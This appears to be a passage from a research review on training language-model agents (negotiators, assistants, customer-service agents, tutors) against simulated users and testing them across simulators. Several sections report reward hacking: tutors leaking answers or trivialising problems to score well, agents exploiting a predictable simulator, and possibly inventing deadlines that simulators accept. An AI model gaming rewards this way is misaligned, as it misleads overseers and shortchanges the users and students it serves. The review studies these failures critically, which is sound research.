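limited to values between −1 and 1. No deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. For a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, the buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost $23.24. The trained buyer opened at $10 and bought it for $30, a reward of 0.79. The same model before training had opened at $50 and then offered its whole budget, which is worth nothing. If the budget is below the cost, every permitted deal has a negative reward, so the buyer does best to leave.

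The software protects this reward from one kind of simulator exploitation by intercepting any reply in which the seller model would sell below cost, so the buyer can't profit from a concession that no rational seller would make. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found such concessions in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, where GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with OpenAI's o3 model when no profitable deal existed. But the rule only enforces a minimum price. A seller that lets every stubborn buyer have the goods for a few cents above cost would still pass the check, and it would have much the same weakness as the 2017 imitator.

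Early in training, the buyer's opening offers fell quickly, until the seller began walking away and the share of completed deals dropped. The buyer then raised its opening offers and the share recovered. Later it lowered them again without losing deals. Liu and colleagues credit this last phase to better persuasion. That may be right, but the curves would look similar if the buyer had simply learned how long this particular seller holds out. Because the seller sometimes refused, the buyer did learn that offering too little can lose the deal, but people might not refuse at the same prices.

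### Tests with unfamiliar models

Liu and colleagues had the buyer negotiate with GPT-5.4 as the seller to see whether the buyer had learned more than its training partner's habits. They also tested GPT-5.4 as a buyer, which gives some idea of how much tougher the new seller was.

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4 buyer's reward | GPT-5.4 buyer's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
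| Training seller | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75.0% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half, but the other buyer's did too, so the harder opponent explains much of the fall. The trained buyer also stayed ahead of every other buyer tested. The change in deal rates looks more like simulator exploitation, because the trained buyer's failure rate tripled from 8% to 25% while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. When the researchers told the original seller model to be unyielding, the trained buyer's reward dropped to 0.117, still higher than the other buyers' rewards.

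The average reward of 0.408 may be too high. Liu and colleagues give the same figure for the buyer's average share of the surplus in completed deals, but the two can't be equal if a quarter of negotiations failed and earned nothing. Either the average reward was closer to 0.31 or the share in completed deals was closer to 0.54. The buyer would still lead GPT-5.4 in both cases, but by an uncertain margin.

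The same group then trained a seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The seller has seven messages to divide among three buyers with different hidden budgets. Its reward for a sale is (P − C) / (L − C), with a maximum of 1, where P is the sale price, C is the seller's cost and L is the list price. The reward is 0 if no deal is made and −1 if the seller sells below cost. If a buyer bids over its budget, the software makes it try again. The trained seller's average reward was 0.580, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.1, and 99.5% of its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget.

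The researchers then changed several conditions at once, with five buyers, nine messages and no control over opening bids. The trained seller scored 0.540 and GPT-5.1's score rose to 0.400, so the trained seller's lead shrank by more than two thirds. Liu and colleagues point out that uncontrolled opening bids revealed more about the buyers' budgets, which made the task easier for the untrained models. The trained seller closed 70.7% of deals and GPT-5.1 closed 95.1%.

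This was a weak cross-simulator test because the supposedly diverse buyers were three versions of the earlier paper's buyer, saved at different points in the same training run. All three had learned to bargain against the same seller model. A person shopping for second-hand goods has had no such training and may give up after one firm reply.

Training can also make an agent less stubborn. Bergemann and colleagues first trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of another language model, DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the Qwen3 models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then restored the deals but reduced the models' share of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. They recommend explicitly penalizing bad deals and training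 against a wider range of opponents.

Their tournament between untrained models shows why human tests are still necessary. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, much higher than the other models, yet it took the largest share of the surplus and closed 95.6% of possible deals. Opening high therefore didn't lose it deals with other language models. The agents of 2017 and 2018 also did well against their simulators, but people walked away from negotiations with them.

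All the opponents in these three 2026 studies were language models, so it is unknown whether the trained buyers and sellers would earn more from people than untrained ones would. Testing this would be affordable. Chawla and colleagues compared six agents in 583 conversations with people, and Bergemann and colleagues mention FishBargain, an untrained bargaining agent that its developers tested with real sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

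## Experiments that change only the simulated user used in training

In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues found that their flight-booking strategy failed with a new simulator. They warned that a weak strategy can look good only because its developers train and test it with the same simulator. Developers of language-model assistants still commonly use the same simulator for both.

Switching simulators at test time shows only that scores depend on the simulator. To find out whether the choice of simulator affects real users, researchers have to train otherwise identical agents against different simulators and then let people use them. Suh and colleagues did this with general-purpose assistants.

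### One assistant, four simulated users

The researchers trained a separate copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against each of four simulated users. All four simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. After each conversation of up to five turns, two other language models read the transcript and a summary of what the user wanted, and each gave a score from 0 to 10. The copy being trained never saw the summary. The judges, scoring rules and training algorithm were the same for every copy.

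Three of the four simulators were role-players. The basic one received a goal and wrote all its own messages. The second opened each conversation with a real WildChat user's message, then role-played the rest. The third did the same but also received a random personality, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. The fourth, the fine-tuned simulator, was trained on about 269,000 WildChat conversations and also began with real opening messages.

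The first test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements.

| Training partner | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% |
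| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator produced the best assistant, 7.9 points ahead of the one trained with the basic role-player. Using real opening messages alone closed 3.0 points of that gap, an easy improvement for any developer who has a collection of first messages. In the human test, people compared only the assistants trained with the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Those simulators differ in both how conversations begin and how they continue, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two differences.

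### The test with 283 people

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people on Prolific and asked each to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants picked a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who the readers would be. They then saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

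| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the basic role-player therefore produced little or no improvement with real people. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval extends to almost 55%. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% would take roughly 130 people per pair.

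Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found it long-winded when they wanted something short. They liked the complete, tidy drafts from the assistant trained with the role-player but complained that it was stiff and used too many bullet points. The untrained assistant was concise but sometimes lost track of earlier details.

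The human test was narrow. On WildBench, the two trained assistants differed most in creative writing, by 12.9 points, and did not differ significantly in maths or coding, so people tested them on the kind of task where the simulator seemed to matter most. Participants also judged individual replies, so the win rates don't show whether anyone ended up with a better personal statement. Finally, the assistants had only 3 billion parameters. A much larger one might already handle the vague follow-up messages that the fine-tuned simulator provided as practice, and so gain less from training with it.

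### Testing each assistant with every simulator

Suh and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test, in which each assistant talked to every simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had encountered in training. This simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with role-player with real openings | Trained with role-player with personalities | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
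|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Comparisons are most useful within a row, because scores are higher with some simulators than with others. With the basic role-player, all four trained assistants score within about a point of each other, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would see no reason to prefer any of them. With the second fine-tuned simulator, their scores differ by almost ten points. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row, even with role-players that weren't used in its training.

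Its lead over the assistant trained with real openings also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator got longer, but stayed about the same as conversations with the role-player did. One would expect this if an assistant that misreads one odd follow-up message then faces an even less familiar situation on the next turn.

Suh and colleagues suggest cross-simulator tests as a practical substitute for human ones, and their test did identify the assistant that people preferred. But the assistant trained with the basic role-player also scored 12 points higher than the untrained one (72.9 against 60.9), while people had no clear preference between the two. A developer who relied on this test would have wrongly believed that training with the role-player was worthwhile. The scoring probably explains part of this mismatch, because the same judges provided the cross-simulator scores and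 the training rewards. With different judges on WildBench, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained one only 55.4% of the time.

### Do larger simulators make better training partners?

Giving role-players a more capable underlying model made little difference. Suh and colleagues tried two newer models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, in the role-player that had personalities. The assistants trained with them satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the assistant trained with the original model. The researchers conclude that role-players don't benefit from scale. That is slightly too strong, since the assistant trained with the larger new model beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons, just enough to be statistically significant.

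Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the WildBench items, so most of the gain came from the largest simulator. Training with the 7-billion-parameter simulator worked at least as well as training with a role-playing model more than four times its size. This is probably because a larger fine-tuned model gets better at predicting what people write, whereas a larger role-playing model gets better at being a helpful assistant. All these results come from this one benchmark, so it is unknown whether people would notice the difference.

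### Why *CollabLLM* improved results with people

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence that training against a role-player can help real users. In a study with 201 people, its trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time participants spent by 10.4%, compared with the same assistant before training. Suh and colleagues copied their basic role-playing prompt from *CollabLLM* and followed its protocol for the human study, including the three kinds of writing, so neither the prompt nor the tasks explain why the two studies' results differ.

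The difference in rewards may explain more. Wu and colleagues valued each message by simulating how the conversation might continue after it. They scored those continuations on the quality of the result and how engaging the conversation was, with a penalty for length. An assistant trained this way can learn that asking a question now leads to a better document later. Suh and colleagues gave every message in a conversation the same credit, whether or not it was useful. They also trained on whatever WildChat users had asked for, while *CollabLLM*'s training tasks included writing documents. *CollabLLM*'s assistant was more than twice as large as theirs, with 8 billion parameters.

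The two human studies also measured different things. In the *CollabLLM* study, each participant worked with a single assistant and rated the finished document and the experience. In the side-by-side study, both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had chosen. If one asked a good question, the other could use the answer too, so the design hides some of the benefit of asking. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won, so the design can't have hidden all of it.

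No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. The two studies are still compatible, because *CollabLLM* did not compare its role-player with a fine-tuned simulator. When the reward favors questions, an assistant may learn to ask them by training with a role-player, even if it would learn more from a simulator trained on human messages.

### A follow-up with much smaller differences

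*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with smaller models, in which the choice of simulator made little difference. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant was trained against 4-billion-parameter simulators, all of which began with real opening messages. The untrained assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items. When the same outside judge provided the reward, training raised this to 39.8% with a role-player and 40.6% with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator. That gap is 0.8 points, compared with 4.9 points in the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues' experiment, between the role-player with real openings and the fine-tuned simulator.

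The best result, 41.4%, came from a simulator that also privately rated each reply, with the rating used as the reward. This removed the need for a separate judge and cut the computation for training by more than half. But the simulator's ratings agreed only moderately with those of real users (a rank correlation of 0.38 on the *SimulatorArena* conversations). Because one model produces both the simulated user's messages and the ratings, an assistant trained this way can also exploit that model's weaknesses in both.

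Naous and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the earlier ones, and the simulators do rank in the same order in both experiments. However, their margins of error account only for repeated sampling from each trained assistant, not for variation between training runs, and no people used these assistants. The evidence for the advantage of fine-tuned simulators therefore comes mainly from the earlier experiment, which did include people.

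### How an agent exploits a predictable simulator

In Zeng and colleagues' customer-service experiment, the agent trained with a low-temperature customer eventually did worse with an unfamiliar one. The way temperature works suggests how a predictable simulator can lead to exploitation. At temperature T, a language model's probability p(w) of choosing w as its next word changes to

p_T(w) ∝ p(w)^(1/T)

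Suppose that at temperature 1, the simulated customer volunteers a useful hint 60% of the time after a certain kind of question from the agent. If a single word choice decides this, the odds of a hint are 1.5 to 1. At temperature 0.1 they become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the customer gives the hint 98% of the time. An agent that discovers this question then collects the reward almost every time and gets hardly any practice at managing without the hint. At temperature 1, it has to learn what to do in the 40% of conversations where the customer doesn't give the hint.

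Zeng and colleagues suspect that their low-temperature agent learned something of this sort, but they don't identify the phrases it used, so the mechanism is plausible but not demonstrated. Raising the temperature is also a limited remedy. It makes the simulator sample more evenly from replies that are already likely, but it won't produce behaviour that has almost no probability under the model, such as hanging up in the middle of a refund.

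The experiment also affects how to interpret the project's main result, in which its best agent completed 79.5% of τ²-Bench tasks, up from 40.7% before training. Imitating about 3,000 successful conversations raised its score to 62.7%, and reinforcement learning added the other 16.8 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer both in training and in this test, while several competing agents were tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The agent had trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, so most of the gain may well be real. But testing it with the same simulated customer it trained with couldn't have revealed a problem, since the low-temperature agent also did well in that kind of test.

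### A simulator trained to be difficult

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, built a simulator specifically for training agents. They first trained a 9-billion-parameter model to predict people's messages in 62 collections of conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies to teach it to produce a private thought before each message.

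Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 awkward habits found in those conversations. For example, a simulated user might judge an answer by a standard it never mentioned, add requirements once the agent has made progress, or refuse to answer a clarifying question. The reward was higher if a habit appeared at a suitable moment and seemed natural, and was halved if the simulator described the habit instead of acting it out.

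The researchers then trained two agents with the same algorithm, one against this simulator and the other against GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine simulators that neither agent had encountered.

| Test users | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five general-purpose models | 26.0 | 29.4 | 3.4 |
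| Average of four purpose-built simulators | 26.2 | 29.7 | 3.4 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the other agent with all nine simulated users, by between 1.5 and 4.6 points. Its lead was just as large with general-purpose models as with purpose-built simulators. It also scored higher with GPT-5.6, which is closely related to the model the other agent trained with. This is good evidence that the agent learned more from training with MIMESIS than how to handle one peculiar user. Another method turned the simulator's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent and raised the average score across all nine from 29.5 to 31.1.

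All nine test users were language models, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer the agent trained with MIMESIS. Phan and colleagues offer some evidence that their simulator is realistic. On τ-bench, its calibration error against human results was 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. But the human success rate they use, 63.6%, is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with an agent built on GPT-5.2, while the agent in the simulated conversations was built on GPT-5.5. If the human figure comes from that study, general-purpose simulators may seem lenient partly because they were talking to a better agent.

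### Training with less forthcoming users

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained agents with simulated customers who leave things out, as real customers may, and found that this didn't work. Their method changes only how much of the customer's message reaches the agent. The simulator writes a normal reply, then a program gives each sentence a fixed chance of being replaced by a marker for inaudible speech. The simulator isn't told that anything is missing. They didn't have to prompt it to be vague, which may also change the simulated customer's goals or behavior.

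The researchers trained agents with replies that were complete, had 20% of their sentences masked, or had 40% masked, then tested each agent under all three conditions. The table gives success rates for their 4-billion-parameter agent on τ²-Bench's shop tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings.

| Sentences masked in training | Shop tasks, complete replies | Shop tasks, 40% masked | Bookings, complete replies | Bookings, 40% masked |
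|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking hurt every agent, and training with masked replies didn't reliably reduce the damage. On the shop tasks, this training lowered success with fully informative customers by seven to nine points and didn't raise it with the other customers. Its best result in the table is 77.1% on bookings, 2.5 points above the agent trained with complete replies. That gain is smaller than the variation between three repeats of a single training setup in the same study, which differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing different levels of masking, or increasing it gradually, didn't help either.

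The agent's main difficulty was recognising which missing detail mattered. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a masked message, but success rates barely changed. The researchers also took 150 booking conversations in which the masking seemed to have removed a necessary detail and reran each from that point with different changes. Restoring the missing text raised success by 11.0 points. Asking once for it to be repeated recovered 41% of that gain (25% in the 105 cases that passed a closer check), while asking after every masked message recovered only 12%.

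Changing the learning algorithm improved success more than changing the simulated customer. Bao and colleagues had the agent keep a hidden note of what the task required, what was still missing and what it had tried. The algorithm compared turns with matching notes across conversations, so it could reward a good question even if the conversation later went wrong. When 40% of sentences were masked in the test, the new method raised booking success to 81.5% for an agent trained with masked replies and 80.8% for one trained with complete replies. That was a gain of more than six points with either kind of customer, compared with a difference of less than one point between the two kinds. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that a simulator can provide useful experience that goes unused when credit is assigned in the usual way.

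The result doesn't contradict the gains from fine-tuned simulators. Masking removes sentences at random and marks every gap, whereas people tend to leave out what they think is obvious or would rather not discuss, with nothing to show that it's missing. Bao and colleagues tested no people, so their experiment rules out one simple remedy within simulation but doesn't show how their agents would handle a real customer who forgets to mention a second suitcase.

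### Errors that all simulators share

A little algebra shows what cross-simulator tests can detect. Let S_j(π) be policy π's average score with simulator j, and write it as

S_j(π) = H(π) + c(π) + d_j(π)

where H(π) is the score with people, c(π) is an error common to all the simulators in the test, and d_j(π) is the error peculiar to simulator j. If Δ stands for the change that training produces, the gain with simulator j is ΔH + Δc + Δd_j. Subtracting the gain with another simulator, k, from the gain with j leaves Δd_j − Δd_k. Both the real improvement and the common error cancel out.

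In Suh and colleagues' table, the assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20.0 points when tested with that simulator and 12.0 with the fine-tuned one. The 8-point difference suggests that some of the gain depended on the training partner. The remaining 12 points could be real improvement, shared error or a mixture, and this test can't separate the two. Adding more simulators averages out their individual errors but doesn't reduce c, the error they share, so the agreement of nine simulators in the MIMESIS experiment is less reassuring than it looks.

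Different simulators can share errors because the same judges score every conversation or because of how the simulators were made. MIMESIS was trained on human conversations, but GPT-5.5 helped to decide whether its behaviour was natural enough to reward, so it could still reproduce a language model's version of a difficult customer. Simulators also typically have no money at stake and no memory of how the agent treated them in earlier conversations. If they all accept whatever the agent tells them, an agent that learns to invent deadlines will do well with all of them.

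A cross-simulator test can also raise false alarms, because a new simulator may be harder for every agent. The test therefore needs an untrained agent for comparison. Results can also depend on how long the agents are trained. In an exploratory run, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a smaller model as the customer and another with a larger one. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with its own training partner, but after eight the order had reversed.

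The test is most informative when the new simulator is built from different human data and a different judge scores the conversations. It can still detect only behaviour that its simulators can produce. In the books, hats and balls game, a second imitator trained on the same human dialogues would probably have given in to repeated demands as the first did, so the developers would have discovered the walkaways only in negotiations with real people.

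## Tutors trained and scored on simulated students

Tutoring is harder to simulate than a sale or a refund because its success depends on what the student can later do alone. A simulated student has to behave realistically during the conversation, as a simulated customer does, but it also has to learn. The lesson doesn't change the weights of the language model playing the student, so the model keeps only the transcript.

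### A reward for the correct final answer

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have a student model, Llama-3.1-8B, attempt the same problem again eight times after the conversation. The tutor's reward is the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty λ if any judge objects to the teaching. The student still has the transcript in its context during these attempts, so it can raise its score by copying from it.

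With no fine, the student seems to have mostly copied from the tutor. It solved about 22% of the test problems before tutoring and about 58% afterwards, not far below the 66% of such problems that the tutor model could solve alone before training. The table shows the results as the fine increased.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate, in points | Conversations that gave the solution away |
|---|---|---|
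| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained on the judges' verdicts only | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the solve rate by only five points. Further increases had uneven effects. The tutor with λ at 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with λ at 1, so some of the differences between neighbouring rows are probably due to chance.

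A little arithmetic shows how much the fine depends on the judges. Suppose giving the answer away raises the solve rate by 15 points more than guiding the student does, which is the gap between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5. Suppose also that the judges reject a fraction q of the conversations that leak and none of the others. Leaking then pays whenever

0.15 > q · λ

With λ at 0.5, the judges must catch more than 30% of leaks for leaking to lower the tutor's expected reward, while 10% is enough with λ at 1.5. But no penalty discourages a kind of leak that the judges never recognise. Tutors trained with small penalties sometimes reduced the problem to fragments such as "2+3=?", which leave the student almost nothing to work out.

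Even people can fail to notice when a tutor gives away its answer. In one problem, somebody presses the square-root key instead of the square key and gets 9. The number entered was 81, so the correct answer was 6,561. The trained tutor led the student to 81, said that 81 was correct and that it wasn't giving the answer away, and then asked for the answer. The student said 81, and the tutor congratulated it. The tutor would have earned no reward for this wrong answer, but Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present the conversation as an example of good guidance, evidently because the questions and encouragement looked like teaching.

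No real students used these tutors, as the researchers acknowledge. They add that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether students can apply their learning elsewhere.

### A reward for the next reply

The method in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* scores each tutor message separately:

s = w · y + (1 − w) · g

Here y is the predicted probability that the student's next reply will be correct, g is GPT-4o's rating of the message against a teaching rubric (scaled from 0 to 1), and w is usually 0.5. At each point in a set of recorded maths dialogues, the researchers collected four possible messages, one from the human tutor and three from language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring message in each pair whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

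The trained tutor's messages were predicted to get a correct reply 65% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's and 45% for the human tutors'. They scored 9.37 out of 10 on the rubric, almost the same as GPT-4o's 9.40. Raising w generally increased predicted correctness but lowered the rubric score, a trade-off similar to the earlier one.

The trained tutor achieved this mainly by asking easier questions. In one dialogue, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract what she paid. The human tutor pointed this out and told the student to try again, which had a predicted success rate of 33%. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total, which had a predicted rate of 59%. The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?", which had a predicted rate of 84%.

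Any easier question would raise the predicted chance of a correct answer, whether or not the student came to understand profit. A small step may be what a stuck student needs, but only the rubric discourages a tutor from reducing every problem to simple arithmetic. GPT-4o applied that rubric and had also written the messages that the tutor first learned to imitate.

In a small human evaluation, two university students ranked three messages at each of 50 points in the dialogues by how likely each message was to get a correct reply. The trained tutor's average rank was 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o, a statistically significant lead. However, the two raters' rankings barely agreed with each other (a Kendall's τ of 0.06) or with the model's predictions (0.08). GPT-3.5 simulated the students in the recorded dialogues, so the predictor had learned which questions GPT-3.5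 tends to answer correctly.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors* warns that looking only one reply ahead can also lead a tutor to simply give the answer. Its tutor instead chooses broad teaching actions for their long-term effect. This improved outcomes by 50% over a prompted tutor, again with simulated students.

### Why a language model makes a poor learner

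A capable model playing a student can write "I'm confused", but the knowledge that would clear up the confusion still influences what it writes next. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this the competence paradox and argues that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned. Its mistakes therefore tend to be superficial departures from an expert's reasoning, whereas a student with a real misconception makes the same mistake wherever the misconception applies. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists "fake confusion" among the hazards of simulated students. A tutor can get credit for correcting a misunderstanding that never existed, or one that disappears much faster than a real one would.

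Using a weak model as the student avoids part of this problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues chose problems that their student model solved between 1% and 60% of the time, so its failures were real. But a model that solves a problem in two attempts out of ten can already produce the solution, and almost any sensible hint may make that solution more likely. The same hint is less likely to help a child who has never learned about negative exponents to use them. Vague hints will therefore tend to look more effective in simulation than they are with real students.

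The prompt also made the simulated student easier to teach. Its instructions were that the model would be tested at the end and should collaborate with the teacher, who knew more maths. A student with these instructions has little reason to guess, lose interest or press the tutor for the answer, as some real students do.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a simulated student used to estimate a quiz's difficulty only needs to reproduce what students get right and wrong at one moment, while one used to train a tutor must also reproduce how teaching changes students. They want developers to state what the simulated student knows, what causes its errors and how its knowledge changes. Their scale for these statements runs from nothing specified to a student calibrated on records of people learning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues use a prompt in which the student "may or may not know" how to solve the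 problem, which would put their simulated student at the bottom of this scale.

The judge can add to these errors. Adak and colleagues warn of circularity when the same or closely related models play the student and grade the lesson. If a model playing the student tends to end conversations with a neat summary of the method, and the same model as judge scores such summaries as evidence of understanding, the tutor will learn to prompt summaries. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a student from the Llama family, a training judge from the Qwen family and a test judge from the Gemma family. This makes a shared quirk less likely, but models from different companies can still be wrong in the same way about what a good lesson looks like.

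Simulated students can also be given too much information. A student simulator with access to the answer may solve the problem even after a useless lesson. If its profile says that the student confuses area with perimeter, it may reveal the confusion immediately, which makes a supposedly personalised tutor look better at identifying misunderstandings than it is.

### Comparing simulated students with real ones

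In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested simulators on 382 real chats from the learning platform Eedi, in which trained tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice maths problems. They used another 1,529 chats for training and tuning. At each turn, a simulator received the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message, which the researchers compared with what the student had actually written.

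They compared the replies on six aspects: the kind of move (such as answering or asking for information), whether the answer was right, which mistake it contained, what the reply implied about the student's knowledge, the language, and how well the reply led to what the tutor said next. The table shows the first three. The basic prompt was adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used for their simulated student.

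| Simulated student | Same kind of move | Right or wrong when the student was | Same mistake when the student made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, shown a summary of the student's behaviour in that conversation | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on real students | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, then trained on the six aspects | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

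Fine-tuning helped simulated students most in matching the kinds of moves real students made and the language they used. Real students averaged about four words per message, while a prompted model given an example conversation averaged eleven. When a tutor offered to leave one student to enter the answer, the student wrote "yes", but a prompted model wrote a full sentence naming the option it would choose.

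The prompted models did slightly better on correctness than the fine-tuned ones, but mainly because they usually gave the right answer and so did most students. When a student made a mistake, the prompted models almost never made the same one. Even when given a summary of the student's errors, they did so less than a fifth of the time. Three people with experience in maths teaching or tutoring checked 190 turns and found much the same pattern.

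These low figures don't show exactly how bad the simulators are, because nobody knows how often two real students would make the same mistake after the same conversation. Still, a tutor trained with the prompted student would get hardly any practice with the mistakes these real students made. The fine-tuned students had a different weakness. They wrote in much the same way whoever they were imitating, whereas some real students were talkative and others sounded helpless throughout.

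Scarlatos and colleagues also caution against relying on their measures for a simulator trained on them, because the simulator may learn to exploit errors in the automatic scoring.

### StudentSim and its chess tutor

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build simulators that match individual learners and also respond to teaching. For chess, they first trained one model on 100,000 records from 100 players on the website Lichess, then adapted a copy to each of 30 other players using 1,000 of that player's records. They did the same on a smaller scale for 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. The chess model predicted a player's moves less well when the first stage used that player's records repeated 100 times instead of records from many players.

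Each simulator received two scores from 0 to 100. Fidelity measures how well its response matches the learner's own, and responsiveness measures how often it reaches the correct response after guidance from a tutor.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 23.2 | 51.5 | 71.9 | 90.7 |
| English writing | 51.4 | 56.2 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
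| Maths | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 91.8 |

The chess result for fidelity is impressive, since a specialised program that predicts human moves from a player's rating scored 45.4. The maths result is much weaker than it looks, because the real students answered 70.6% of the test problems correctly. A program that always picked the correct answer would therefore score about 71, higher than StudentSim.

Responsiveness measures how often the simulated learner reaches the right answer after guidance, not whether it reacts as the real learner would. In chess and maths, that comparison is impossible because a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so the real learners never saw it. A student who never failed to learn would get a perfect score, so StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 might even mean that it is less realistic. StudentSim switched to the correct chess move 99.6% of the time when the guidance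 explained the move, and 76.5% of the time when the guidance only asked leading questions. The second figure seems high for players who had just made a mistake in that position.

The difference between those two rates again raises the problem of answer leakage, because a tutor trained on this simulator does best by stating the move. Yang and colleagues countered this in their own tutoring experiment. The tutor sees a position and a player's mistake and writes advice, and the simulator then chooses a new move. A chess engine measures how much better the new move is, and the reward is based on this improvement multiplied by two scores, one for following the intended teaching style and one for describing the board accurately.

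Eight competitive players rated this tutor, its starting version, and a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, without knowing which was which. The starting version had learned only from examples of good advice.

| Tutor | Advice without misleading errors | Teaching quality, 1–5 | Personalisation, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
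| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

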